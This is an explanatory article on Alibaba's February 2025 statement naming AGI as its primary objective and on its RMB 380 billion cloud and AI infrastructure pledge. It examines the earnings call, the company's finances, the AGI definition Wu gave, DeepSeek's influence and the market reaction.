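# Alibaba's February 2025 AGI objective and its 380-billion-yuan AI and cloud spending pledge

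## Alibaba and the weeks before the announcement

On 20 February 2025, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told investors on a quarterly earnings call that the company's "primary objective" was the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. He said Alibaba would spend more on cloud and AI infrastructure over the next three years than it had over the previous ten, but he did not give a figure. On 24 February, Alibaba notified the Hong Kong stock exchange that it planned to invest at least RMB 380 billion (about $53 billion). Many accounts conflate the two dates.

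### An online retailer with a cloud business

Alibaba, founded in 1999 and based in Hangzhou, mainly ran online marketplaces in early 2025. Taobao and Tmall served shoppers in China, while AliExpress, Lazada and Trendyol served buyers abroad. The group also owned Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage from its data centres so that customers do not have to run their own servers. Chairman Joe Tsai and Wu named e-commerce and cloud computing as the group's two core businesses in Alibaba's *Letter from our Chairman and our CEO* (2024).

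The two differed greatly in size. The table gives figures for the last three months of 2024 from Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2024 Results* (2025). Adjusted EBITA, in the last column, is operating profit before share-based pay, amortisation and certain write-downs.

| Segment | Revenue (RMB billion) | Change on a year earlier | Adjusted EBITA (RMB billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao and Tmall | 136.1 | +5% | 61.1 |
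| International e-commerce | 37.8 | +32% | −5.0 |
| Cloud | 31.7 | +13% | 3.1 |
| Logistics (Cainiao) | 28.2 | −1% | 0.2 |
| Local services (maps, food delivery) | 17.0 | +12% | −0.6 |
| Digital media and entertainment | 5.4 | +8% | −0.3 |
| All others | 53.1 | +13% | −3.2 |
| Whole group, net of internal sales and unallocated items | 280.2 | +8% | 54.9 |

Taobao and Tmall earned more profit than the whole group because most other segments lost money. Cloud brought in roughly a tenth of revenue and a much smaller share of profit, so the shopping businesses would have to pay for much of any large AI programme.

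Investors in AI were nevertheless interested in the 13% growth in cloud revenue. Excluding sales to Alibaba's own subsidiaries, the growth was 11%. Revenue from AI-related products had more than doubled year on year for the sixth quarter in a row, but Alibaba did not disclose the base. When Ronald Keung of Goldman Sachs asked on the call how large that revenue had become, Wu repeated the growth rate and gave no amount, according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

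Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips, and charges against profit over several years. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after that spending. Alibaba was already building cloud infrastructure before the events of early 2025. In the December quarter its cash from operations rose 10% to RMB 70.9 billion, but its free cash flow fell 31% to RMB 39.0 billion, which it attributed mainly to spending on that infrastructure.

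Alibaba also develops its own foundation models, called Qwen. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted by others to many uses. Alibaba had been releasing Qwen models openly since August 2023, and by the end of January 2025 developers had built more than 90,000 derivatives of them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The models read and produce tokens, which are small units of text or other data. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and both training and inference take a great deal of computing power. Alibaba had a commercial reason to give models away. Tsai and Wu argued in the company's letter that the open versions of Qwen bring in users who then need computing resources, which Alibaba Cloud sells.

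### The clampdown and the new leadership

Alibaba adopted this strategy after several bad years. In October 2020 its co-founder Jack Ma publicly attacked China's regulatory system. A month later the authorities stopped the $37 billion stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate. The listing would have been the largest ever, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China fines Alibaba record $2.75 billion for anti-monopoly violations*. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba a record RMB 18.2 billion. Caixin's *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling* (2021) reported that the fine was for forcing merchants to choose between Alibaba's platforms and those of its rivals.

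The campaign spread to ride-hailing and online education, and it hurt Alibaba's cloud business and reputation. Li Chengdong, head of the Beijing think-tank Haitun, said in Fortune's *Alibaba surges as comeback for Jack Ma's empire takes hold* (2025) that poor relations with the government "must have led to a huge loss of clients". Alibaba later cut its cloud prices to win customers back. Officials began softening their tone in 2023, and in August 2024 the antitrust agency praised the "effective results" of three years of corrective work it had demanded of Alibaba, as The Edge Malaysia (2024) reported.

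Tsai and Wu took over during this thaw, on 10 September 2023. Tsai had been executive vice-chairman and also owned the Brooklyn Nets basketball team. Zhang (2023), in *Alibaba elevates Brooklyn Nets owner Joseph Tsai to chairman*, called the leadership change a surprise. Wu is an engineer and one of the company's founders. According to Alibaba's announcement of the succession (Alibaba, 2023), he started as technology director in 1999, became chief technology officer of the payment service Alipay and later of Taobao, and then ran search, advertising and mobile. His predecessor, Daniel Zhang, was to stay on as head of the cloud unit, but on the day of the handover Wu took charge of that too, as acting chairman and chief executive. Alibaba still planned to spin the unit off then, but by the following May Wu and Tsai were calling cloud a core business.

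On his third day, Wu wrote to staff that the company's two priorities would be "user first" and "AI-driven", and he warned that a company that failed to keep up with AI would lose its place, according to Malay Mail's *New Alibaba Group CEO lays out strategic priorities for staff* (2023). The May 2024 shareholder letter explained that "user first" meant letting shoppers' experience guide product design, because returning shoppers attract merchants. "AI-driven" meant putting AI into every Alibaba business and selling computing power to others who wanted to do the same. The letter also said the company was interested in exploring AGI.

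### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1 and said it performed on a par with o1, a model from the American company OpenAI (DeepSeek, 2025). Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training. The model generated 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them by comparing mathematical results with known solutions or running code against tests. The training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. For the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used no human examples of reasoning at this stage. Its accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer during training. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so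 DeepSeek added readable examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

Anyone could download R1, alter it and sell products built on it. DeepSeek did not release the training data, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) uses the term "open weights" rather than "open source". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

R1 was also cheap, at $2.19 per million tokens of output against $60 for o1. The reported training cost of V3, the model underneath R1, was about $5.6 million, which many people doubted. The research organisation Epoch AI recalculated it from DeepSeek's published details. It multiplied 2.66 million hours of chip time by $2 an hour to get about $5.3 million, and estimated perhaps another $1 million for the reasoning training to turn V3 into R1. It found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs. These figures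 cover only chip time for the training runs, not salaries or earlier experiments. Epoch AI also thought that most of the price gap came from OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's very thin ones, so the difference in the computing the two models needed was smaller than the prices implied.

On Monday 27 January, with DeepSeek's free assistant ahead of ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%. The company lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered on Wall Street, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Fortune (2025) also reported steep falls at the chip companies Broadcom and TSMC. The price of these shares rested on the belief that better AI would need ever more chips. If a small Chinese company could match OpenAI for a few million dollars,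 the large American companies had perhaps put too much money into AI, and The Edge Singapore attributed the sell-off to this worry. A free model also threatened anyone who hoped to charge a high price for a similar one.

Alibaba responded the same month with Qwen2.5-Max. Like V3, it is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves computing by using only some parts of the network for each token. Alibaba reported leading results on recognised benchmarks and offered the model through its chat service and cloud platform. Unlike R1, Qwen2.5-Max was not a reasoning model, but on the February call Wu promised that a "deep reasoning model" built on it would follow soon.

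### Apple, Xi Jinping and the rise in the shares

Chinese technology shares, including Alibaba's, rose on the same news that had pulled Nvidia down, because it suggested that Chinese companies could compete with the leaders in AI. Tsai then confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. By the day of the call, Fortune was describing the arrangement as a vote of confidence in Alibaba's technology.

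On 17 February, three days before Alibaba's results, President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs at a televised symposium. Jack Ma, who had largely disappeared from public view after 2020, attended. According to Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (2025), Xi praised the private sector and called the country's economic problems "surmountable", which observers widely took as support for large technology companies. That support had commercial value for Alibaba, whose cloud business had lost clients while the company was out of favour. By 20 February, Alibaba's market value had risen by about $100 billion since the start of the year, but it remained far below its peak before the clampdown.

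EHangzhou's *Alibaba to invest 53 billion USD in cloud, AI infrastructure* (2025), published on a Hangzhou government website, presented the investment as coming after the symposium and amid the growth of China's AI industry. EqualOcean's *Alibaba Announces CNY 380 Bn Investment in Cloud and AI* gave the same context and quoted Wu's remark that the AI boom had "far exceeded expectations". Alibaba's own statement (2025) did not mention the symposium and referred to the earnings call and the "user-first, AI-driven" strategy. The order of events proves little about whether the symposium prompted the pledge. Alibaba's infrastructure spending was already cutting into free cash flow in the last quarter of 2024, so the meeting can at most have affected the size of the plan or when and how it was announced.

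### The question about DeepSeek on the call

Nvidia's shares had just fallen because investors feared that AI companies were overspending, so Alibaba had to explain why Wu was proposing to spend more than ever. Alex Yao, an analyst at JPMorgan, came close to asking about this. He said that DeepSeek's models were free, so the money had moved from language models to the computing power they run on. He asked whether Wu agreed, and how far computing power was anything more than a commodity, a good that buyers take from whoever sells it cheapest.

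Wu answered through an interpreter that nobody could yet be sure how models would earn money. He said the differences between vendors' models were narrowing, as was the gap between open and closed models. But both kinds needed a cloud network to host them, so Alibaba would benefit from the spread of either, and he called hosting the "clearest monetization pathway" available. He compared AI to the electricity of a new era and Alibaba's cloud to the power grid.

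This amounted to a yes to Yao's first question, and it explains why R1 alarmed Alibaba less than it alarmed Nvidia's shareholders. Good free models hurt a company that depends on selling access to its own, but a company that rents out computing power can gain if cheaper models lead people to use them more. Wu had some evidence that they did. He told Keung that demand for inference had exploded since the Chinese New Year and made up 60% to 70% of new demand. That covered only about three weeks and he gave no volume, but it is consistent with customers having begun to run models in earnest.

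He did not answer the second question, and his comparison makes it more pressing, because the electricity a grid carries is a commodity. An open model has to run somewhere, but the machines may belong to a rival cloud company or to the customer. Wu came closer to an answer when Jialong Shi of Nomura asked whether Qwen could make money by itself. He conceded that its direct revenue was "relatively low", but said developers who build on Qwen would naturally deploy their work on Alibaba Cloud because it was the most efficient place to run it, and customers who pay for access to Qwen might buy other services too. That is a reason to keep developing Qwen, but it does much less to explain why someone who wants to run R1 should rent the machines from Alibaba when any other provider is free to offer the same model. On that point, Wu argued only that more customers would let Alibaba lower the cost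 of what it was building. He also warned Keung that the investment would weigh on margins as the company wrote it off, and that fierce competition would keep cloud margins in China different from those abroad.

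## What Wu meant by AGI and why he wanted it

Wu made the AGI statement in reply to the first question of the session, from Alicia Yap of Citigroup. Yap pointed out that capital expenditure had almost doubled in one quarter, to RMB 31 billion, and asked how much Alibaba would spend in the coming quarters, whether it had a three-year budget it could share, and how the spending would affect cloud margins and group profit. According to StatementDog, Wu began with his overall view of AI and why Alibaba was investing in it "so aggressively", and he mentioned AGI in that part of his answer.

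Wu had just given a prepared speech on the same strategy. Alibaba (2025) published the text and counted more than 20 uses of "AI", but the speech does not use the term AGI. Wu said Alibaba would spend more on three things: infrastructure, foundation models and the applications that run on them, and AI for its existing businesses.

### How far the objective reached

In the interpreter's English, Wu began "when it comes to Alibaba's AI strategy" and then called AGI the "first and foremost goal" and the "primary objective". Press reports soon dropped the reference to AI strategy. Fortune (2025) described AGI as the company's primary objective. OODA Loop's *Alibaba CEO Wu Says AGI Is Now Company’s ‘Primary Objective’* does the same in its headline, but also reports that Alibaba still counted e-commerce as the core of its operations.

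Wu's other statements that day fit a narrower reading, that AGI was the first goal of the AI strategy only. In Alibaba's results release, he promised to keep to the company's "strategic priorities in e-commerce and cloud computing". He ended his prepared speech by talking about the same two businesses.

Some of the support for the broader reading comes from Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, where the first bullet point of *Alibaba’s Core Businesses Reignite Growth as AI Strategy Delivers Strong Results* is "The pursuit of AGI is Alibaba's primary objective". Dolphin Research, in its minutes of the call, rendered the sentence as "For Alibaba Group, pursuing AGI is the primary goal". Dolphin probably worked from the Chinese, because on another point its minutes match Wu's Chinese where the interpreter's English does not, so its wording deserves some weight. The Chinese text in MarketBeat's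 *Alibaba Group Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) starts just after this sentence, so it can't be used to check the wording.

When Alibaba announced the pledge four days later, it called AGI its "primary long-term objective". The interpreter had not said "long-term". The addition makes the goal easier to reconcile with the priorities in the results release. Tsai and Wu used similar language in June 2025 in their annual letter to shareholders, *集團主席和首席執行官致股東的信* (2025). The letter still listed "AI-driven" as a strategic priority and described AGI as a long-term goal that people around the world would reach together by building on Alibaba's open models. Most likely, AGI was the main aim of Alibaba's AI work and a distant aim for the group as a whole. It did not displace online shopping, which earned most of the money.

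### The Chinese and English versions

Wu answered in Chinese, and MarketBeat's transcript, which includes both languages, shows that the English interpretation differed from what he said. Lydia Liu, the head of investor relations, had told listeners that the interpretation was only for convenience and that the original would prevail if the two differed.

| Point | Wu's Chinese, in translation | The interpreter's English |
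|---|---|---|
| Standard for AGI | Able to do more than 80% of what humans can | Able to "replace or achieve" 80% of human capabilities |
| Source of the standard | The "so-called standard definition" | "There have been studies", followed by a correction |
| Size of the AI industry after AGI | Very probably the largest in the world | Omitted |
| Effect on half of GDP | AI may affect or replace it | AI could influence "or even replace" it |
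| Share of tokens that clouds will generate | 90% | 95% |
| Alibaba Cloud's aim | To be one of the largest networks supplying AI | Omitted |
| Open models that will need a cloud host | Most | All |

The idea that AI might take over paid work came from Wu, not the interpreter. Wu left the word "replace" out of his definition, but he used it a moment later about GDP. The interpreter's mention of studies is a more serious slip, because it suggests that research supported the figures, and Wu cited none at that point. Alibaba's own account matches Wu's Chinese remarks on the size of the industry, quoting him as saying that AI would "very likely become the world's largest industry" if someone achieved AGI (Alibaba, 2025).

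### What 80% leaves open

The industry has no agreed definition of AGI, although Wu presented his figure as the standard one. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba's Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans*, called AGI "a somewhat hazy goal". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wu's standard is easier to meet in that the AI only has to match people, but harder in that 80% is a higher threshold than "most". OpenAI also requires autonomy and counts only economically valuable work, whereas Wu counted human abilities in general.

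Wu's version is less exact than it looks, because he did not explain what the 80% is a share of. Two AI systems could each do 80% of the work and have very different effects on wages. Suppose every job consists of ten equal tasks. An AI that did eight tasks in every job would leave each worker with a fifth of the old work. Employers might then cut staff, or keep everyone and produce far more, and people who were good at the remaining tasks might even earn more than before. An AI that did all ten tasks in eight out of ten jobs would put most people out of work and leave the rest untouched.

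Wu spoke of "abilities", and most jobs need several at once, such as reading, planning, talking to customers and handling objects. If a job needs five abilities, and an AI has an independent 80% chance of having each one, the chance that it has all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An AI could therefore meet the standard and still be unable to do most jobs from start to finish. Wu also did not say whether he meant the abilities of an average person or an expert.

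### The argument for building data centres

Wu gave his reasons for the spending in the same answer. In order, the argument runs as follows:

1. New uses for AI appear as models become more capable.
2. AGI would be able to do more than 80% of what people can do.
3. Pay for human work makes up about half of world GDP.
4. AGI could therefore affect or replace about half of GDP, and AI would very probably become the world's largest industry.
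5. Cloud networks will generate about 90% of all tokens.
6. Alibaba should therefore invest heavily in cloud and AI infrastructure.

As evidence that more capable models create new uses, Wu cited content creation and search, which he said had arisen "precisely as a result" of earlier advances in models. That is a fair account of the past. If each advance brings new customers, the investment can pay off along the way even if AGI never arrives. But this does not mean Alibaba has to make the advances itself, since by Wu's account its cloud can earn money from hosting anyone's models.

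The figure for pay is about right. The International Labour Organization estimated labour's share of world income at a little over 52% in 2024. That includes the earnings of the self-employed, such as small farmers and shopkeepers, so wages and salaries alone come to less. Wu counted physical as well as mental work. A language model alone cannot lay bricks or care for a patient, so AI would also need capable robots to reach all of this half of GDP, and Wu did not mention them in this answer.

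Wu's own numbers do not support the step to half of GDP. If AI can do 80% of human work, and pay for that work is 50% of GDP, AI could replace work worth 80% of 50%, or 40% of GDP. The Labour Organization's figure for pay gives about 42%. To replace the full half, AI would have to do all paid work. Since Wu said "more than 80%", 40% could be a minimum, but only if the work AI could do made up at least 80% of the wage bill and employers found AI cheaper than people in every case. AI could easily "affect" half of GDP, as Wu also said, but that is a much weaker claim. A technology can affect most of an economy while the companies that sell it earn a small part of the total.

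Wu based his forecast about tokens on efficiency. He argued that only a cloud network could run such large models at the lowest cost, and that data centres around the world could deliver the results to developers fastest. This is persuasive for the largest models, but smaller ones can run on a phone or a laptop, and a company with an open model can run it on its own servers. The number of tokens is also a poor guide to revenue, because a token from a small model costs much less than one from a large model. Wu's 90% estimate also covered all clouds together. He described Alibaba as the largest cloud provider in its region and the fourth largest in the world, so rivals would host many of those tokens. That is consistent with his stated aim for Alibaba Cloud to be one of the largest networks of its kind.

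### Who would collect the wages

The biggest weakness in the argument is that the wages AI replaces don't all become revenue for AI companies. Suppose an employer pays RMB 100,000 a year for a piece of work, then buys an AI service that does it for RMB 10,000. The seller receives RMB 10,000. The other RMB 90,000 goes to the employer as profit or, if the employer has competitors, to customers as lower prices. The split depends on competition among AI sellers, and DeepSeek's prices had just shown how severe that could be. Lower prices encourage people to use more, but after a 90% price cut, usage has to grow tenfold for revenue to recover.

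Economic theory partly supports Wu, at least if computing power stays scarce. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo modelled an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages in the model approach the cost of the computing that would do the same job, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Most income then goes to the owners of the computing power, which would favour a company with data centres over one that only sells access to a model. However, Restrepo's AGI can do all valuable work, rather than 80%, and his result is about the owners of computing power as a group. Alibaba would have to share the income with every other cloud company and pay the makers of its chips.

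Wu responded to the problem of falling prices by comparing AI to electricity and the cloud to the grid. The interpreter shortened his reply. In the original Chinese, Wu first told Yao that cloud networks would probably gain the most if intelligence became a commodity. He accepted that AI itself might become cheap and interchangeable, and was betting on the network that delivers it.

The comparison with electricity supports Wu's forecast of a very large AI industry much better than it supports any idea that the industry would take in half of world GDP. Almost all economic activity depends on electricity, yet people spend relatively little on it. The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $3 trillion at an assumed average price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than 3% of a world GDP of about $110 trillion. Alibaba could still do very well with a modest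 share of an industry that size. The two markets also differ, since many grid companies hold local monopolies under public regulation, while Wu described the Chinese cloud market as fiercely competitive.

In his answer to Yap, Wu gave no date for AGI and did not mention any dangers from it. He told Yao that the technology was still at a very early stage and that models might one day replace many engineers and scientists, which he discussed as a business opportunity. He did not discuss what would happen to the workers whose pay made up the half of GDP he had cited, or whether they could still afford to buy goods on Alibaba's platforms.

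### AGI in Alibaba's statements before and after the call

Alibaba's leaders had discussed AGI before February 2025. Tsai and Wu mentioned it in their May 2024 letter to shareholders. That September, in a speech at Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara conference carried by Alizila's *AliViews*, Wu said that AI had advanced faster in the previous 22 months than in any earlier period, but that "we remain in the early stages of the AGI transformation". Alibaba's (2024) Chinese record of the November 2024 earnings call contains the same assessment and a prediction that AI would move beyond phone screens and change industries in the physical world. The new elements in February 2025 were the rank Wu gave to AGI and his economic case for pursuing it.

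Two months later, on 10 April 2025, Jack Ma took a different line in a rare appearance before staff in Hangzhou, warning that AI should not replace people and should protect their livelihoods. "We're not trying to make machines more like humans," he said, as Ding reported. Most of the value in Wu's calculation came from work that employers would no longer pay people to do. Ma was talking about what AI should do and Wu about what it might be worth, so their positions do not strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to see how Alibaba could collect much of that value while protecting every livelihood.

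Wu's language had moved closer to Ma's by the next Apsara conference, on 24 September 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he said there that the goal of AGI was to free people from 80% of routine work. In February, the 80% had referred to human abilities as a whole, a much higher bar. 李 (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, reported that Wu now regarded AGI as a certainty and only a starting point. Alibaba's final goal was artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every area, and Wu expected it to improve itself.

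Wu described three stages of AI development. In the first, AI learns from written human knowledge and acquires a general ability to reason. In the second, which he thought the industry had reached, it acts for people by using software tools and writing code. In the third, it improves itself and surpasses people.

Wu went further on 7 November 2025, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He said that the industry was entering a second stage in which AGI was already "a present reality", according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025). In September he had defined that stage by AI's ability to act for people, and had treated AGI as certain to come. By the standard he set on the February call, his new claim would mean that AI could already do more than 80% of what humans can. An AI that uses tools and writes code falls well short of that, particularly in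 physical work. Wu was probably using the term more loosely than he had in February, though he may have been making a very bold claim.

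## The 380-billion-yuan pledge and the first responses to it

On the February call, Wu added a rough schedule to his comparison with the past decade but gave no total. Spending would be "more or less equal" each year, according to StatementDog's transcript, but could vary by quarter because suppliers need time to deliver equipment and data centres take time to set up.

On Monday 24 February, Alibaba announced the total in a one-paragraph notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, saying it would invest "at least RMB380 billion", or $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI infrastructure within three years. The comparison with the past decade appears only in a longer statement that Alibaba put on its website the same day. The sum is $52 billion at the exchange rate in Alibaba's quarterly results, and press reports use both dollar figures.

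### What the pledge left open

Alibaba labelled the pledge a forward-looking statement under a 1995 American law that gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong. It warned that competition, the economy or tensions between countries could change the outcome, and said it had no duty to update the announcement unless the law required it.

Alibaba did not say when the three years would start. They could run from the announcement or from 1 April 2025, when its next fiscal year began. Moving the period by one quarter could add or remove about RMB 32 billion, or 8% of the total.

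Alibaba also did not define what counts toward the pledge. The filing uses the word "invest" and does not mention capital expenditure (capex). In the December quarter of 2024, Alibaba reported capex of RMB 31.8 billion, or RMB 31.4 billion without land and construction for office campuses. Even the smaller figure covers the whole group, including shops and warehouses. When capex rose in the March quarter of 2024, Alibaba attributed "the majority" to cloud infrastructure, so some of the money went elsewhere. Measuring progress by group capex would therefore overstate it a little. But it could understate progress if Alibaba counts rent on leased data centres, which companies mostly record as a running cost.

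Alibaba also did not divide the money between chips and buildings, or between China and other countries. Fortune noted the lack of detail on the day. Gary Yu of Morgan Stanley had already asked on the call how much Alibaba would spend on chips, how many of them would be American, and what it would do if Washington tightened its export restrictions. Wu replied that he was not at liberty to break down the equipment costs. He said Alibaba had designed its cloud to work with many kinds of chip, so policy changes "will not affect us". That design makes it easier to switch suppliers, but it does not guarantee that enough chips will be available, or that substitutes will perform as well for the same price. Since the pledge is in yuan, Alibaba could meet it and still end up with much less computing power than it had planned.

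The RMB 380 billion covered only infrastructure, one of Wu's three areas for investment, according to Chen in *Alibaba Sinks After CEO Says Chinese Firm Will Invest USD52 Billion*. Wu separately promised a substantial increase in research spending on foundation models but gave no figure. The boundary between the areas is slightly unclear, because he also promised more computing power for Alibaba's existing businesses, which presumably sits in the same data centres.

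### The size of the pledge

Spread over 12 quarters, RMB 380 billion is about RMB 31.7 billion a quarter. Alibaba had just spent RMB 31.8 billion in one quarter, so the pledge amounted to continuing to spend at about that rate.

That rate was very new, however. The table shows average quarterly spending on property and equipment, excluding office campuses. The figure for the past decade comes from a Barclays estimate of almost RMB 270 billion in total, reported in *Alibaba Vows Investment in Cloud and AI Infrastructure* (Li, 2025), and may include offices.

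| Period | RMB billion per quarter |
|---|---|
| Past decade (Barclays' estimate) | 6.8 |
| October to December 2023 | 7.3 |
| April to September 2024 | 14.5 |
| October to December 2024 | 31.4 |
| The pledge, if spread evenly | 31.7 |

If Barclays was right, Wu's remark on the call already implied spending of more than RMB 270 billion, and the announcement raised that minimum by about RMB 110 billion. Alibaba compared the pledge with its past spending on AI and cloud. Caixin's *Alibaba’s $53 Billion Bet on an AI and Cloud Expansion Windfall* (2025) used a harder test, comparing the pledge with total capital expenditure over the decade, and called it the largest private commitment to cloud and AI hardware in China.

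Alibaba could afford the pledge. The chief financial officer, Toby Xu, told investors that net cash stood at RMB 378.5 billion at the end of 2024, almost the same as the pledge. Alibaba held RMB 610.0 billion in cash and similar investments and owed RMB 231.5 billion of debt. It would not have to spend all its net cash, because its businesses kept producing more. Operations generated RMB 136.0 billion in the nine months to December.

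But Alibaba was already returning most of that cash to shareholders. In the same nine months it spent RMB 111.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks and RMB 60.3 billion on property and equipment, which together exceeded its cash from operations. At the pledged rate, nine months of infrastructure would cost RMB 95 billion. If cash from operations stayed the same, about RMB 41 billion would be left for shareholders, and anything more would have to come from savings, borrowing or asset sales. Yuan Liao of CITIC Securities asked on the call what would happen to the $20.7 billion that the board had authorised for further buybacks. Alibaba replied that buybacks would continue, taking the share price into account, but gave no amount.

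The pledge came to about $18 billion a year for three years, which was small by American standards. Amazon planned to spend almost twice the three-year total in 2025 alone. Its planned spending for that year was $100 billion, compared with $75 billion for Alphabet and up to $65 billion for Meta, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Alibaba’s Tsai warns of ‘bubble’ in AI data centre build-out* (2025). Microsoft expected to spend $80 billion in its fiscal year to June.

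The plan was very large relative to Alibaba's cloud business, which had revenue of RMB 31.7 billion in the December quarter. Alibaba was proposing to spend an average of about that much each quarter on infrastructure, before paying for staff or electricity. The plan could make financial sense only if cloud revenue grew much faster than the 13% Alibaba had just reported.

### The pledge of 2020

Alibaba had made a similar pledge in April 2020, when it said it would invest RMB 200 billion in cloud infrastructure over three years (Huang, 2020, *Alibaba will invest $28 billion in the cloud*). Vey-Sern Ling of Bloomberg Intelligence calculated at the time that the spending would roughly equal the cloud unit's revenue over those three years, the same ratio as in 2025.

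Capital expenditure probably fell well short of that target. Alibaba spent RMB 17.4 billion on property and equipment in the last nine months of 2023 and RMB 60.3 billion in the last nine months of 2024. If it had also spent RMB 200 billion between April 2020 and March 2023, the total for these periods alone would be RMB 278 billion, more than Barclays' estimate for the entire decade. This calculation assumes that Barclays counted all capital expenditure up to the end of 2024. Alibaba may also have used a broader measure in 2020, since that plan included developing technology such as AI chips, and companies usually record much of that cost as research. In 2025, Alibaba again pledged a large total without a definition that outsiders could check.

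### Share prices from 20 to 25 February

Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. The table combines prices from Chen, The Edge Malaysia's *Alibaba shares open at three year-high as quarterly revenue rebounds* (2025), and Zhang's *Alibaba Soars After Quarterly Profit More Than Triples* (2025). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the next day's percentage change.

| Date | Market | Price | Change on previous close |
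|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | New York | $135.97 | +8.1% |
| 21 February | Hong Kong | HK$138.50 | +14.6% |
| 21 February | New York | about $143.70 | about +5.7% |
| 24 February | Hong Kong | about HK$135.70 | about −2% |
| 24 February | New York | $129.04 | −10.2% |
| 25 February, 1.40 p.m. | Hong Kong | HK$131.90 | −2.8% |

Fortune reported that the New York price had risen by as much as 11% in early trading on 20 February. On 25 February the Hong Kong price fell by as much as 7.9%, which largely reflected the New York close of $129.04. Each New York security represents eight Hong Kong shares, so that close was worth about HK$125 a share, almost exactly the level to which the Hong Kong price fell. By early afternoon it had regained more than half of the loss.

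### Why the shares rose

Alibaba published its results and held the call before trading opened in New York on 20 February, so we cannot tell from the timing how much of the rise was due to the results and how much to Wu's statements. The results were good. Revenue was only 0.3% above the average forecast of analysts polled by the data company LSEG, but adjusted earnings per New York security were RMB 21.39, compared with the RMB 19.47 analysts had expected, according to Li. Cloud growth had also risen from 7% to 13% in one quarter. On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that the American investor Ryan Cohen had built a stake of about $1 billion in Alibaba.

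Analysts mostly discussed the results and AI together. Daniel Ives of Wedbush Securities said the cloud business was much stronger than Wall Street had forecast and that Alibaba's AI strategy was accelerating. Catherine Lim and Trini Tan of Bloomberg Intelligence thought Alibaba had fended off its rivals in shopping and cloud, making good longer-term results more likely even if higher investment reduced profit through fiscal 2026. Barclays' analysts said that great opportunities "often require significant investment". None of the analysts quoted in these reports gave the AGI objective as a reason to buy the shares. On the call, Yu mentioned Wu's claim about half of world GDP only to ask how Alibaba would make money from it.

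The shares rose for two days even though Wu had announced record spending and said margins would probably shrink. Investors evidently did not object to heavy spending in itself, at least while results were this good.

### Why they fell

News reports gave different reasons for the fall in Alibaba's shares on 24 February. Chen linked it to the pledge, and InvestmentNews' *Microsoft, Alibaba rocked as investors weigh their AI investments* (2025) linked it to worries about the pledge's effect on profits. Wittenstein (2025), in *Alibaba shares tumble as Trump order stirs China trade angst*, blamed an investment memorandum that President Donald Trump had signed on 21 February. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Presidential Memorandum on America First Investment Policy*, the memorandum tightened oversight of Chinese investment in the United States and of American investment abroad, including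 holdings of shares. The part about shares is more worrying for a Chinese company with many American shareholders.

Other Chinese companies fell too, which is evidence that the memorandum caused the drop. An index of Chinese shares traded in New York fell by as much as 6.3% during the day, and the video site Bilibili and the cloud company Kingsoft Cloud each lost more than 10%. Alibaba's pledge can hardly explain Bilibili's fall. But Alibaba fell by as much as 11%, well over the drop in the index, so something specific to Alibaba probably contributed. Its shares had also gained about 70% since the start of the year, against 18% for the index, and some investors may have sold to take profits.

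The cost of the pledge probably does not explain the whole fall. Alibaba lost about $34 billion of market value in New York trading that day, and the pledge was roughly $15 billion above the minimum spending that investors could already infer. Even if they expected all the extra spending to be wasted, it would account for less than half of the loss. But they may have taken the figure as a sign of lower profits for many years.

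A further cause may have been doubt about demand for data centres. On 21 February, analysts at TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of US capacity, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centres, analyst says*. They suggested that Microsoft might be building more than it needed. Their report reached a wide audience on 24 February, the day Alibaba announced its spending pledge.

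Alibaba's shares fell only about 2% in Hong Kong, which makes the reaction harder to explain. The memorandum had been public since the weekend, and Fortune published its story on the pledge at 2.17 p.m. Hong Kong time, before the market there closed. American investors may have feared the memorandum more because it concerned their own holdings, or the Microsoft story may explain the difference. Subtracting the fall in the index would remove the movement common to Chinese technology shares, but it would not separate the effects of the pledge, the Microsoft news and profit-taking. The effect of either piece of news could be isolated only if investors had learned of it on a day with no other important news.

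### Joe Tsai on AI spending

Tsai was on the February call, but StatementDog's transcript lists no answers under his name. Its speaker labels are not entirely reliable. One answer about online shopping appears under Wu's name, although Xu credited it moments later to Jiang Fan, the head of e-commerce.

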